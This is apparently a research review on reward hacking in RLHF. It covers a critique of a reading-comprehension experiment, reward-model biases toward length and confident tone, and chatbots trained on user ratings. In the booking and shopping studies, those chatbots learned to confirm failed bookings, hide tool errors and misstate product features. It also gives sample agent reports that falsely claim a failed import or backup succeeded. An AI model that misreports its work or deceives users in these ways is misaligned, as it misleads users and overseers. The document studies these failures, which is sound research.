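Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's runs do not support their conclusion that the reward hacking in the original training runs was "entirely due" to the two omissions. The story does matter a great deal for learning to answer correctly, since accuracy ended more than 20 points higher with it than without it. But if the omissions were enough to cause reward hacking, it should have returned when they reintroduced the omissions. Something about the older model or prompts must have contributed. To find out whether the omissions were necessary, someone would have to train Llama 2, or a version that can read longer texts, with the original prompts and the full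 stories.

The critics anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a newer model or slightly more realistic prompts are enough to remove the effect, the original finding is fragile either way. They also doubt that Llama 2 would have hacked its reward if it could have gained so much by answering truthfully. Both points are reasonable, but the finding could be fragile without the omissions explaining everything, and the point about Llama 2 is a prediction.

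The ablation's result is also closer to the original than it seems from the labels. Accuracy fell by about two points in one case and stayed near chance in the other, and with so few runs a gap of that size could be luck. The critics note that the reward curves in their figure show only that the proxy reward increased over training. If this includes the ablation, its policy earned higher scores without becoming much more accurate. That would count as reward hacking in the wider sense most researchers use, and it resembles what Wen and colleagues reported.

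The new prompts may also have given the reward model some of the evidence it was missing. They tell the policy that a fact checker will compare its quotations with the story, and they tell the reward model to distrust any quotation without a "verified" mark. If the marks stayed in place during the ablation, the reward model could still recognise invented quotations without seeing the story, so the ablation did not fully restore the original fault.

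The re-run also covers only the general reward model, although Chandna, Fluri and Carroll see no reason why the task-specific one would avoid the same problem. They had no human evaluators, and nobody has measured how convincing the policy's arguments are on the 28% of questions it gets wrong. They accept that training on human approval can teach models to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback, but they dispute how much the original experiment shows about ordinary training on annotators' judgements.

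### Separating the grader's gap from the policy's

The critics gave the story to both the reward model and the policy in their re-run, so the result cannot show which omission mattered more. A two-by-two experiment would give the story to neither, only the reward model, only the policy, or both, and keep the model, the prompts and the rest of the training the same.

| | Policy reads the full story | Policy reads only the opening |
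|---|---|---|
| Reward model reads the full story | the critics' re-run | no run with a reward model |
| Reward model does not see the story | no run | the original experiment and the critics' ablation |

If a policy learns to mislead because the reward model lacks the story, the proxy reward should rise without accuracy whenever the reward model lacks it, even if the policy is given the full text. If the cause is that the policy sees only the opening, the same pattern should appear whenever the policy's view is limited in this way, even if the reward model has the whole story. Both gaps may be necessary, in which case only the conditions of the original experiment would produce the pattern.

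Accuracy alone would be a poor measure, because a policy that has read a tenth of a story will score badly however honest it is. The experimenters could also count invented quotations by having a program search the full story for each quoted passage. They could let the policy answer that the text does not settle the question, since a policy that must pick A or B cannot express uncertainty. People with access to the full story could judge the arguments, as they did for Wen and colleagues.

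Running each combination three times would take 12 training runs. The critics needed about three days for a run with full stories, so 12 runs in sequence would take at most about 36 days. A large AI company could easily afford this, though it is a long time for a project on an academic budget.

The run that Wen and colleagues scored with the answer key roughly substitutes for one of the missing combinations. The grader had the right answer, and the policy usually didn't if the code cut the stories as in the other runs. Wrong answers misled people less in that run, but this may be because the scoring gave no credit for arguments.

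### The programming result

The critique applies less to programming. The code limited problem descriptions to 384 tokens. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's summary says this truncated about 35% of them, but their detailed analysis gives roughly 30%, and they don't explain the difference. Either way, the policy saw most of the problems in full, which was not true of the reading test.

The policy's programs were also limited to 384 tokens. The critics suggest that this may have taught it to write dense code to avoid being cut off, which would make the programs harder for people to check. Wen and colleagues found that wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow after RLHF, and they treated this as one way the model misled people. The length limit might explain some of this, but the critics did no training on this task and would be somewhat surprised if the limits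 explained most of the effect.

The programming reward did not depend on persuasive text, because the grader ran each program and used the results of only two easy tests. A program that passes these tests but fails hard ones earns the full reward, and it will probably also pass the easy tests that a human evaluator writes. In several cases that Wen and colleagues describe, a wrong program written after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests, whereas wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first one.

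A narrow grader can favour work that is worse overall but holds up better in a quick check, so a policy that writes partly correct programs has not always just learned the easy part of the task. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and fooled the evaluator. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was clearly organised and the evaluator found the error. This makes the programming result the stronger of the two results, although nobody has repeated it without the length limits.

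### The original researchers' reply

The original researchers replied that they had left the story out of the reward model's input on purpose, to simulate people who lack the time to check every claim against a long article. They also said that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software, including the library they had used. The largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others might still have this problem.

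They also defended the word "unintended". They had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. Developers often use rewards that a model can exploit, and the researchers argued that this does not make every resulting failure intentional. The flaws in their reward models also differed from the weaknesses of the people who later judged the outputs, so they had not designed the model's deception of those people. They acknowledged that intention is a matter of degree and described the experiment as a model organism, a simplified case built to study a failure.

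Wen and colleagues' human data give some support to the argument about hurried evaluators. Before RLHF, people who had the whole passage on screen misjudged more than 40% of the reading answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Few people can read several thousand words in three minutes, so a reward model that sees no passage may approximate their judgments reasonably well. Wen and colleagues could have tested this by comparing the reward models' scores with their evaluators' judgments, as they did for the programming reward.

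But evaluators' impatience doesn't explain why the policy received only a tenth of the passage. Cost could explain it, though a company that can't afford to show a model whole articles has little reason to train it to answer questions about them. It is also hard to call the experiment a model organism when the paper contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with earlier studies that used deliberately flawed rewards.

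The human results still show that these arguments could convince people who had the passage in front of them but lacked the time to read it. The reward models that shaped the arguments had never seen the passage.

### What the judges in the debate studies had

When the critics asked about the missing story, the first author pointed to the study by Khan and colleagues, whose judges had not read the stories either. Akbir Khan, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman worked on both that study and the disputed paper. The critics answered that the judges had other ways to check what they were told. The debate studies support both the first author's statement and the critics' reply.

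The design goes back to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Two people who had read a QuALITY story argued for different answers in front of a judge who had not read it. Most participants belonged to a university debating team. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge heard only one expert, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

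These judges had help that the reward models in the disputed experiment lacked. They could ask questions and decide when they had heard enough. The experts could quote short extracts from the story, which the software highlighted so the judge knew they were genuine. After each session the judge learned the correct answer, so a judge who had trusted a bad argument could be more careful the next time.

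Khan and colleagues replaced the human experts with language models and had software mark every quotation that matched the story exactly. Language-model judges reached 76% accuracy with debate, 54% with consultancy, and 48% when they saw only the question and the options. Human judges reached 88%, 78% and 60% in the same three conditions.

The verified quotations contributed a good deal to this. Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges were most accurate when they saw only the quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only the arguments. They warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it is right. The reward models in the disputed experiment had no protection against this.

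The debate studies are therefore a precedent for withholding the story, but not for also withholding every means of checking a quotation. They also do not suggest that judging one-sided arguments without the source is normal practice. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF and use it as the baseline that debate should beat.

Khan and colleagues' results provide some evidence about a case the two-by-two experiment left out, in which the writer knows the whole story and the grader does not. In one test, they had language-model consultants write several arguments and kept the one that a preference model without access to the story found most persuasive. The more arguments there were to choose from, the more often the consultants won and the less accurate the judges became. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more than those arguing for the right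 one. This happened even though the consultants had the full text and software verified their quotations, so a grader that hasn't seen the story can favour misleading arguments even when the writer has read it.

That test selected among finished arguments and did not change the model. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 models on full QuALITY stories to persuade a judge that saw only their speeches and quotations. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, which they had to fine-tune first because it agreed with consultants 72% of the time when only half of them were right. Training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, but training consultants to be more persuasive did not raise it. Most of the gap with debate closed when the judge saw separate consultants' arguments for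 both answers together, but training the consultants further still did not raise accuracy.

In both studies, however, the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, whereas the reading policy in the disputed experiment chose its own. It is still unknown whether a policy that has read the whole story and can choose its answer would keep giving the right one when a well-argued wrong answer earns the same reward.

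## What reward models favour when they cannot check an answer

A reward model that cannot check an answer still has to score it, and can use only the text it sees, including how coherent and long the answer is and how confident it sounds. Researchers have measured how much these features affect reward models' scores, but few went on to train a policy against those scores, so there is less evidence about what policies learn.

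### Scoring answers without the question

In a response-only test, a reward model scores several answers to a question, then scores the same answers again with the question or source text removed. If the ranking barely changes, the removed text had little effect on the ranking.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on four reward models for mathematics. A policy wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers counted how often the solution that the reward model scored highest was correct. They repeated this with the question removed, and again with the question replaced by one from a different problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

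| Policy and reward model | No reward model | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, outcome reward model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, process reward model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

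Reward models that were not shown the question still produced between 71% and 93% of the improvement they produced when they were shown it. The Llama rows are more informative because the Qwen policy had so little room to improve that differences of half a point could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is internally consistent. The results fit that conclusion, but a solution to a maths problem usually repeats the quantities in the question, so a grader can reconstruct much of the question when it is missing. The reward models used the question when they had one, since giving them the wrong question made the Llama results worse than using no reward model. An argument about a short story doesn't repeat the story in the same way, so the reward model in the QuALITY experiment probably lost more information than these models did.

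Coherence was also a fairly good sign of correctness here because nobody had trained the policies against these reward models. A policy trained that way could learn to write coherent solutions to an easier problem than the one it was given, and a reward model that doesn't see the question would not detect the switch.

The ranking matters more in such tests than the raw scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that preference training allows all of a reward model's scores for one prompt to shift by any constant. If removing the question lowered every answer's score by two points, the best answer would still be the best, and training that compares answers to the same prompt would give the same result. The constant does matter when developers select training data across many prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated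 from separate responses, the helpfulness of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4 for six open reward models. The models' scores therefore contained useful information about whole prompts as well as individual answers.

### The part of the reward that ignores the prompt

Reward models can learn to neglect the prompt even when they always receive it. Each pair of answers in a preference dataset usually appears with only one prompt, so a reward model can learn to predict people's choices from the answers alone (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*). Mao and colleagues tested a published reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, by replacing the prompts in its training data with others from the same data. The score gaps between preferred and rejected answers still centred on their original values.

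To separate the two influences, they write the reward for answer y to prompt x as r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y). The prompt-free reward r₂ depends only on the answer, and the prompt-related reward r₁ is the rest. For two answers, the gap in reward Δr splits in the same way into Δr₁ + Δr₂. They choose Δr₂ so that, once it is subtracted, the reward model has no preference between the answers on average:

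average over x of σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂(y₁, y₂)) = 1/2.

The average covers the prompts that could have led to these two answers, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, and the first answer scores 3 points higher than the second under one and 1 point higher under the other. The prompt-free gap is then 2, and the prompt-related gaps are +1 and −1. If the first answer instead scores 3 points higher under one prompt and 3 points lower under the other, the prompt-free gap is 0 and the preference depends entirely on the prompt.

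Mao and colleagues derive this rule from information theory. Among the splits in which the prompt-related and prompt-free preferences share no information, they choose the one whose prompt-related preference carries the most information. A binary search finds Δr₂ without a second model. For most datasets, they cannot calculate how likely each prompt was to produce the answers. Instead, they give the true prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among other sampled prompts, so the measured split depends partly on the weight they choose. For example, if the true prompt gets all the weight, the whole gap counts as prompt-free.

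They then trained better reward models by using the split to postpone pairs that already had a large prompt-free gap. In one test, they built a dataset in which the longer answer was preferred 80% of the time. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark where a reward model picks the better of two answers, rose from 50.6% with ordinary training to 55.8% with theirs. With 300,000 pairs from an existing preference dataset, it rose from 72% to 82% for a reward model built on Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 75% for one built on Mistral 7B.

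These gains suggest that ordinary reward models rely too much on the answer alone, but they don't show what share of a typical reward is prompt-free. Mao and colleagues also warn that a simple sum may not describe every reward model. A prompt-free preference can also be right, since a clear answer is better than a garbled one for almost any prompt.

### Length

Length is the best-documented feature that reward models can score without checking the answer. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers, training increased the average output from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared outputs of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. On the other two datasets, 27% and 53% remained.

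One experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded outputs for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO, and the two methods were equally close on the other datasets. OpenAI models judged the comparisons, and they may favour longer answers. But the outputs of the model trained on the length formula averaged only 118 tokens on WebGPT, so length alone can't explain why the judges preferred them.

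Developers have since tried to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a newer version of RewardBench. Each model had to pick between a correct and an incorrect answer to school maths questions. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). The oldest model picked the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. The four newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was verbose, and the accuracy of one of them, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. A policy trained today might therefore learn to leave out working that a reader would need.

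### Hedges and caveats

People also respond to how sure a text sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the assertiveness of model outputs and found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in assertive outputs, which made them seem more accurate than they were.

Reward models show a related bias, mainly against hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an average reward of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for those with expressions of certainty and −1.86 for those with hedges. In the human preference data, annotators also marked down expressions of doubt but did not favour expressions of certainty.

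Fein and colleagues repeated the measurement on current reward models. They compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" on four benchmarks. A hedge on a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. They also separated the questions that a reward model ranked correctly when no answer had a hedge from those it got wrong. The questions it got wrong come closest to a grader that cannot check, although here the grader lacks knowledge and not context. The results for MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, are typical:

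| Reward model | Prefers a hedged correct answer to a flat wrong one | Prefers a flat correct answer to the same answer hedged, on questions it ranks correctly | The same, on questions it ranks wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 46.0% | 64.1% | 48.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.9% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 55.6% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.8% | 95.8% | 82.3% |
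| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46.3% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

The three Skywork models almost always preferred the unhedged answer, whether or not they could identify which answer was correct. Even when the answer was wrong and the hedge was warranted, they preferred the hedged version less than 7% of the time. There were exceptions on other benchmarks. On PlausibleQA, for example, the AllenAI model usually preferred the hedged answer on questions it got wrong.

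The reward models contained some information about whether their rankings were correct. Fein and colleagues found and removed the direction in each model's internal activations that distinguished hedged from unhedged answers. Skywork-Llama-8B then preferred the unhedged answer on 65.4% of the MMLU questions it ranked correctly and 33.7% of those it ranked wrongly. Its average accuracy on the newer RewardBench stayed at 70.1%. A developer could therefore reduce this bias without lowering average accuracy on that benchmark, but the corrected model still could not verify whether a particular answer was true.

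These results concern a stock phrase that contains no specific information. A caveat such as "Two of the tests still fail" states a fact and makes clear that the work is incomplete. Fein and colleagues did not test caveats like that, and reward models may treat them differently.

### One failed run with two reports

Suppose a user asks an agent to move 1,200 customer records into a new database and check that none are missing. The import stops with an error after 840 records, and the agent neither fixes the problem nor runs the check. It could end with either of two messages:

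- **Confident:** "I have moved the customer records to the new database and verified that the data is complete."
- **Candid:** "The import stopped with an error after 840 of 1,200 records. I could not fix it, and I did not run the completeness check."

| What the grader might need to know | Final message alone | Final message and tool log |
|---|---|---|
| The tone, length and detail of each message | visible | visible |
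| Whether the import finished | only what the message claims | the error and the record count |
| Whether the agent ran the check | only what the message claims | no such command in the log |
| Whether the 840 imported records are correct | unknown | still unknown if nothing in the log inspected them |

A grader that sees only the final message can't tell that the confident message and the candid one describe the same failed import. Based on what the grader sees, the confident message might be true, so it can score higher even if the grader has no bias against caveats. Such a bias could widen the gap. The candid message gives more detail, though, which a careful grader might reward.

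The log shows that the work is equally incomplete in both cases and that only one report is accurate. A grader whose instructions mention only task completion should still give both reports the same low score. For the candid report to score higher, the instructions must also give credit for accurate reporting.

### Biased scores and trained behaviour

A bias in a reward model shows which way it would push a policy, but not how far the policy would move or whether the result would mislead anyone.

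For length, Singhal and colleagues observed the whole process by training policies and measuring their outputs, though a longer answer isn't necessarily misleading. The evidence for hedging is weaker. *Relying on the Unreliable* compares finished models and reports that those trained with RLHF use more expressions of certainty than hedges, while base and instruction-tuned models do the opposite. The reward scores suggest that training should remove hedges faster than expressions of certainty, which would produce this difference. Hosking and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes outputs more assertive. Neither result shows that the trained models make more false statements. Fein and colleagues did not examine how much of the bias a policy learns during RLHF.

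Wen and colleagues come closer to showing that training produces misleading text, but their reading experiment can't isolate a reward model's preference for confident text because the story was missing. A cleaner test would train the same policy twice, once against one of Fein and colleagues' original reward models and once against that model with the hedging direction removed. If the first policy made more false claims than the second, the preference for confident text would be the likely cause.

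### When the final message is enough

Some answers contain everything needed to check them. If an agent has to find the prime factors of 8,051 and replies "83 and 97", the grader can multiply the two numbers and confirm that they are prime without seeing the log, so a confident tone can't make a wrong pair pass. But the grader still can't check claims about how the agent reached the answer, such as that it confirmed the result by two independent methods.

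An answer key also lets the grader check answers that can't be verified on their own. The grader can then score an admission of ignorance above a wrong answer, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − λ(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ = 1 and about 99% when λ = 100. When λ = 0, a wrong guess loses no points, so the model has no reason to admit that it doesn't know.

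*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence as a number and adds a reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between that number and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If the reward is the outcome minus the squared difference, a model with probability p of being right does best by stating p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model benefits from giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated but gets a reward of 0.

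A grader that checks claims can also encourage too much hedging, because it may have trouble marking a vague claim wrong. To discourage models from gaming the judge this way, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training image-captioning models, penalises uncertain phrases beyond an allowance that grows with the caption's length. Each excess phrase multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five reduce it to about 61% of its original value. *ClaimDiff-RL* did not tune this rate separately. A developer who set the penalty too high would again give the model a reason to hide doubts that the image justifies.

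## Chat assistants scored on the last reply or on what the user can see

A shop owner asks a chat assistant to set up nightly backups of her website. In turn one, the assistant writes a backup script. In turn two, it runs the script and reports that it copied the database but not the product photos, because the storage service denied permission. In turn three, she asks it to move the backup to 2 a.m., and it prints the whole script again with the new time. In turn four, she asks if everything is ready, and the assistant replies that everything works and that her site will back itself up every night, although nobody has fixed the permission problem.

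A grader that receives only the last reply can penalise it for being vague or badly written, but nothing in the reply suggests that a step failed. If the pipeline instead keeps the last 400 tokens and the reprinted script takes up 600, the grader gets the reply, the owner's question and the end of the script. It can check whether the reply answers her question, but it can't see the earlier report of the failure.

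A grader with the whole conversation can see that the replies in turns two and four conflict. It can't confirm that the last reply is false without the tool log, because the assistant might have fixed the permission and not mentioned it. But it can penalise the assistant for not explaining what happened to the problem it reported.

The assistant could also avoid the contradiction by never reporting the failure. The table shows what each grader could penalise as misleading.

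| What the assistant tells the owner | Last reply | Last 400 tokens | Whole conversation | Whole conversation and tool log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photos failed (turn two), and they still fail (turn four) | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| The photos failed (turn two), but everything works (turn four) | nothing | nothing | the contradiction | the contradiction and the false claim |
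| Everything works (both turns) | nothing | nothing | nothing | both false claims |

Under either narrow view, the honest assistant may well get the lowest score, as the candid report of the failed database import could. If the grader sees the whole conversation, the contradiction lowers the score, but a policy can then improve its score either by repeating the bad news in turn four or by leaving it out of turn two. If the grader scores bad news lower, leaving it out may improve the score more.

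### Bookings that never went through

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on the ratings of simulated users. In one of their four environments, the user could see the whole conversation but not the tool log.

The user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The chatbot collects the details and calls a booking tool, which always returns an error. The user can't see the tool call or the error. The chatbot's instructions allow it to give ticket details only after a successful tool call, and the error message ends with a similar reminder. The instructions also include a note that the user won't know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it.

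The chatbot started as Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another copy of the same model played the user and rated the chatbot's latest reply from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the chatbot with a repeated version of Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single examples labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. In each round, they collected conversations with the current chatbot and labelled the highest-rated one-sixteenth as good and the lowest-rated one-sixteenth as bad. They updated the chatbot on these examples and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

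The chatbot learned to deceive users within a few rounds. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded. In one conversation, it wished a couple a happy anniversary and confirmed their table at a rooftop restaurant whose reservation system was down. At other times it questioned whether the user really wanted to go, or asked for more details as if the tool call had never happened. Williams and colleagues plot the rates of these behaviours as curves and give exact figures for the ratings:

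| Environment used for training | Mean rating there before training | Mean rating there after training | The trained model's mean rating in the booking environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking assistance | 2.91 | 8.28 | 8.28 |
| Advice on a risky decision | 8.35 | 9.50 | 7.68 |
| Therapy talk | 4.30 | 8.61 | 4.62 |
| Political questions | 6.76 | 9.62 | 2.46 |

The model trained to give advice had learned to play down the dangers when users were undecided about something risky, such as skipping a medicine. It had not been trained on bookings, but its rating on them rose from 2.91 to 7.68, and the researchers observed that it consistently lied about them. Telling people what they want to hear can apparently carry over from one task to another, but it doesn't always. The model trained on political questions scored slightly lower on bookings than the untrained one.

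Common safety tests didn't detect the change. The model trained on bookings had the same average scores as before training, to two decimal places, on two tests of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and one of toxic language. In one example where the researchers had it write private notes before replying, it planned to leave out the error on the grounds that mentioning it would not be helpful.

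### How much the hidden error explains

The booking experiment shows that training can produce false reports of success, but not how much of the effect comes from the user's limited view. The prompt for the simulated user includes the sentence "The user doesn't like errors," which gives the chatbot a reason to avoid admitting one. Because the user can't see the tool result, the chatbot can then lie without being caught.

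Separating these two influences would take four training runs, one for each combination of whether the user sees the error and whether the prompt includes the dislike of errors. I would guess that most of the lying would disappear if the user saw the error, but the dislike of errors might still lead the chatbot to change the subject.

The set-up also differs from real use in ways that favour lying. The booking tool never works, so a confirmation is always false. The simulated user never goes to the restaurant, so never discovers that there is no table. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that always fails is unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and say that measuring how often it does would require experiments in real use.

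They also tested whether a few badly chosen raters could be enough to train harmful behaviour. In the therapy environment, when only 2% of users gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged a harmful habit, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from stored notes about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Hidden tool results are a broader problem because even sensible users can't see them.

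### A judge that could see the error

The researchers then added a second grader, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that read the conversations and removed harmful ones from the training data. For bookings, it could see the tool calls. The researchers told it that the user could not see them, and gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

This stopped the chatbot from learning to claim false bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a festival pass but worried about reading subtitles at several films. After the tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. Such a reply deceives the user by omission, even though every sentence in it can be defensible.

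Williams and colleagues were surprised that the judge let many evasive replies through even though it could see the tool call, which gave it the evidence to reject them. They tried several versions of the judge, including one with a five-point harm scale and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples, but none was clearly best. The simulated user's ratings continued to decide which of the remaining conversations counted as good, so training still rewarded the chatbot for avoiding bad news.

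### Ratings before and after the outcome

A user who is given a false confirmation will eventually find out it was false, but by then the rating may already be in the training data. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the rating comes after the user finds out.

Their main environment is an online shop. A customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer can't. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the products or none. With immediate feedback, the customer then rates the service. With hindsight feedback, a language model first simulates the outcome, and the customer learns whether the product has the feature before rating the service.

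Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes. It also compared pairs of conversations, and the researchers trained each chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons. They call the version with immediate feedback RLHF, although no people gave feedback during training in either version.

A separate score, the true utility, measures how well the customer did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,500 and the customer pays $1,800 for another, the score is 0.83.

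The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, with the satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, after simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, after simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the customers bought a product without the feature they needed. They were almost completely satisfied when they rated the chatbot. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained with hindsight said none of the three had it.

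### Why the timing matters

Before the outcome is known, a rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot has just influenced those expectations. Liang and colleagues express this by comparing two averages of the customer's later utility U. Let z be her state of mind after the conversation and s the state of the world:

- **Foresight value:** the average of U over the states s that she considers possible, given z.
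- **Hindsight value:** the average of U over the states s that the outcome simulator considers possible.

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, even if that leads her to a bad purchase. If the simulator doesn't read the conversation, the chatbot can't influence its assessment of the products, so it can raise the hindsight value only by helping her make a better decision.

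They also calculate how much the evaluator could still be missing after seeing N steps of the outcome. If γ is the discount applied to each later step, and rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the hidden remainder can change the difference between two runs by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N = 0, about 1.1 when N = 20 and about 0.05 when N = 50. Seeing more of the outcome therefore brings the comparison closer to the true one. The limit covers only the hidden part of the future, and the simulated part could still be wrong. A weaker simulator was good enough here, as PPO still reached a true utility of 0.12 when the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes.

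The shop experiment is a slightly odd test of hindsight, because whether a television has 8K resolution can already be known during the conversation. A grader with the product table could catch the lie immediately, without simulating a purchase. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of giving the evaluator a fact that the chatbot already had, and revealing the later outcome was one way to do that. With investment advice, nobody yet knows the result, so the simulator would have to forecast it.

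### What shoppers thought afterwards

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people to try two chatbots, both based on Llama 3 8B and trained with DPO. Each person had a shopping requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

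| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected ratings only at the end of the chat would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots. For the one trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings had no significant correlation with how well they did. This is good evidence that the problem affects real people and not just simulated customers, although the study covered only ten shopping scenarios and used replies written in advance.

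### Rewards for the rest of the conversation

An accurate reply can still lead the conversation in a poor direction. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained models on a reward that accounts for the turns after each reply. In the ordinary training they compare it with, the grader scores each reply using the whole conversation so far, but not the turns that follow. In the backup example, that grader would have the failure report from turn two.

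To score a reply, they have GPT-4o-mini play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns. They repeat this to sample several possible continuations and average the scores of the resulting conversations. Each conversation's score is

task score − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's score.

The task score compares the final result with a reference solution, a second term penalises long conversations, and a language-model judge scores qualities such as engagement.

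In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides a complete function but assumes several things about what the user wants, while reply B asks about them first. A judge rating immediate helpfulness prefers A because it looks more complete. An immediate task score gives both replies zero, since A's function is wrong and B contains no function. When the grader can see the next two or three turns, B scores much higher because the user's answers lead to a correct function.

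Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on three tasks:

| | Document editing (similarity to the target text) | Programming (pass rate) | Maths (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained with PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Trained with online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Neither of the first two models was trained on next-reply rewards in this experiment, so the table can't isolate the effect of looking ahead. A smaller comparison on document editing isolates it better. It included three immediate rewards and three that used one, two or three simulated future turns. The rewards with simulated turns led to better documents, shorter conversations and more engagement. The simulated turns are the most likely reason, because one of the immediate rewards used the full formula above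 without them.

In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. It also tended to ask too many questions. On a separate test, it responded to 53% of ambiguous questions with a question of its own, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. One participant complained of having to repeat information already given, which suggests that rewarding a model for how the rest of a conversation goes doesn't ensure that it makes good use of what the user has already said.

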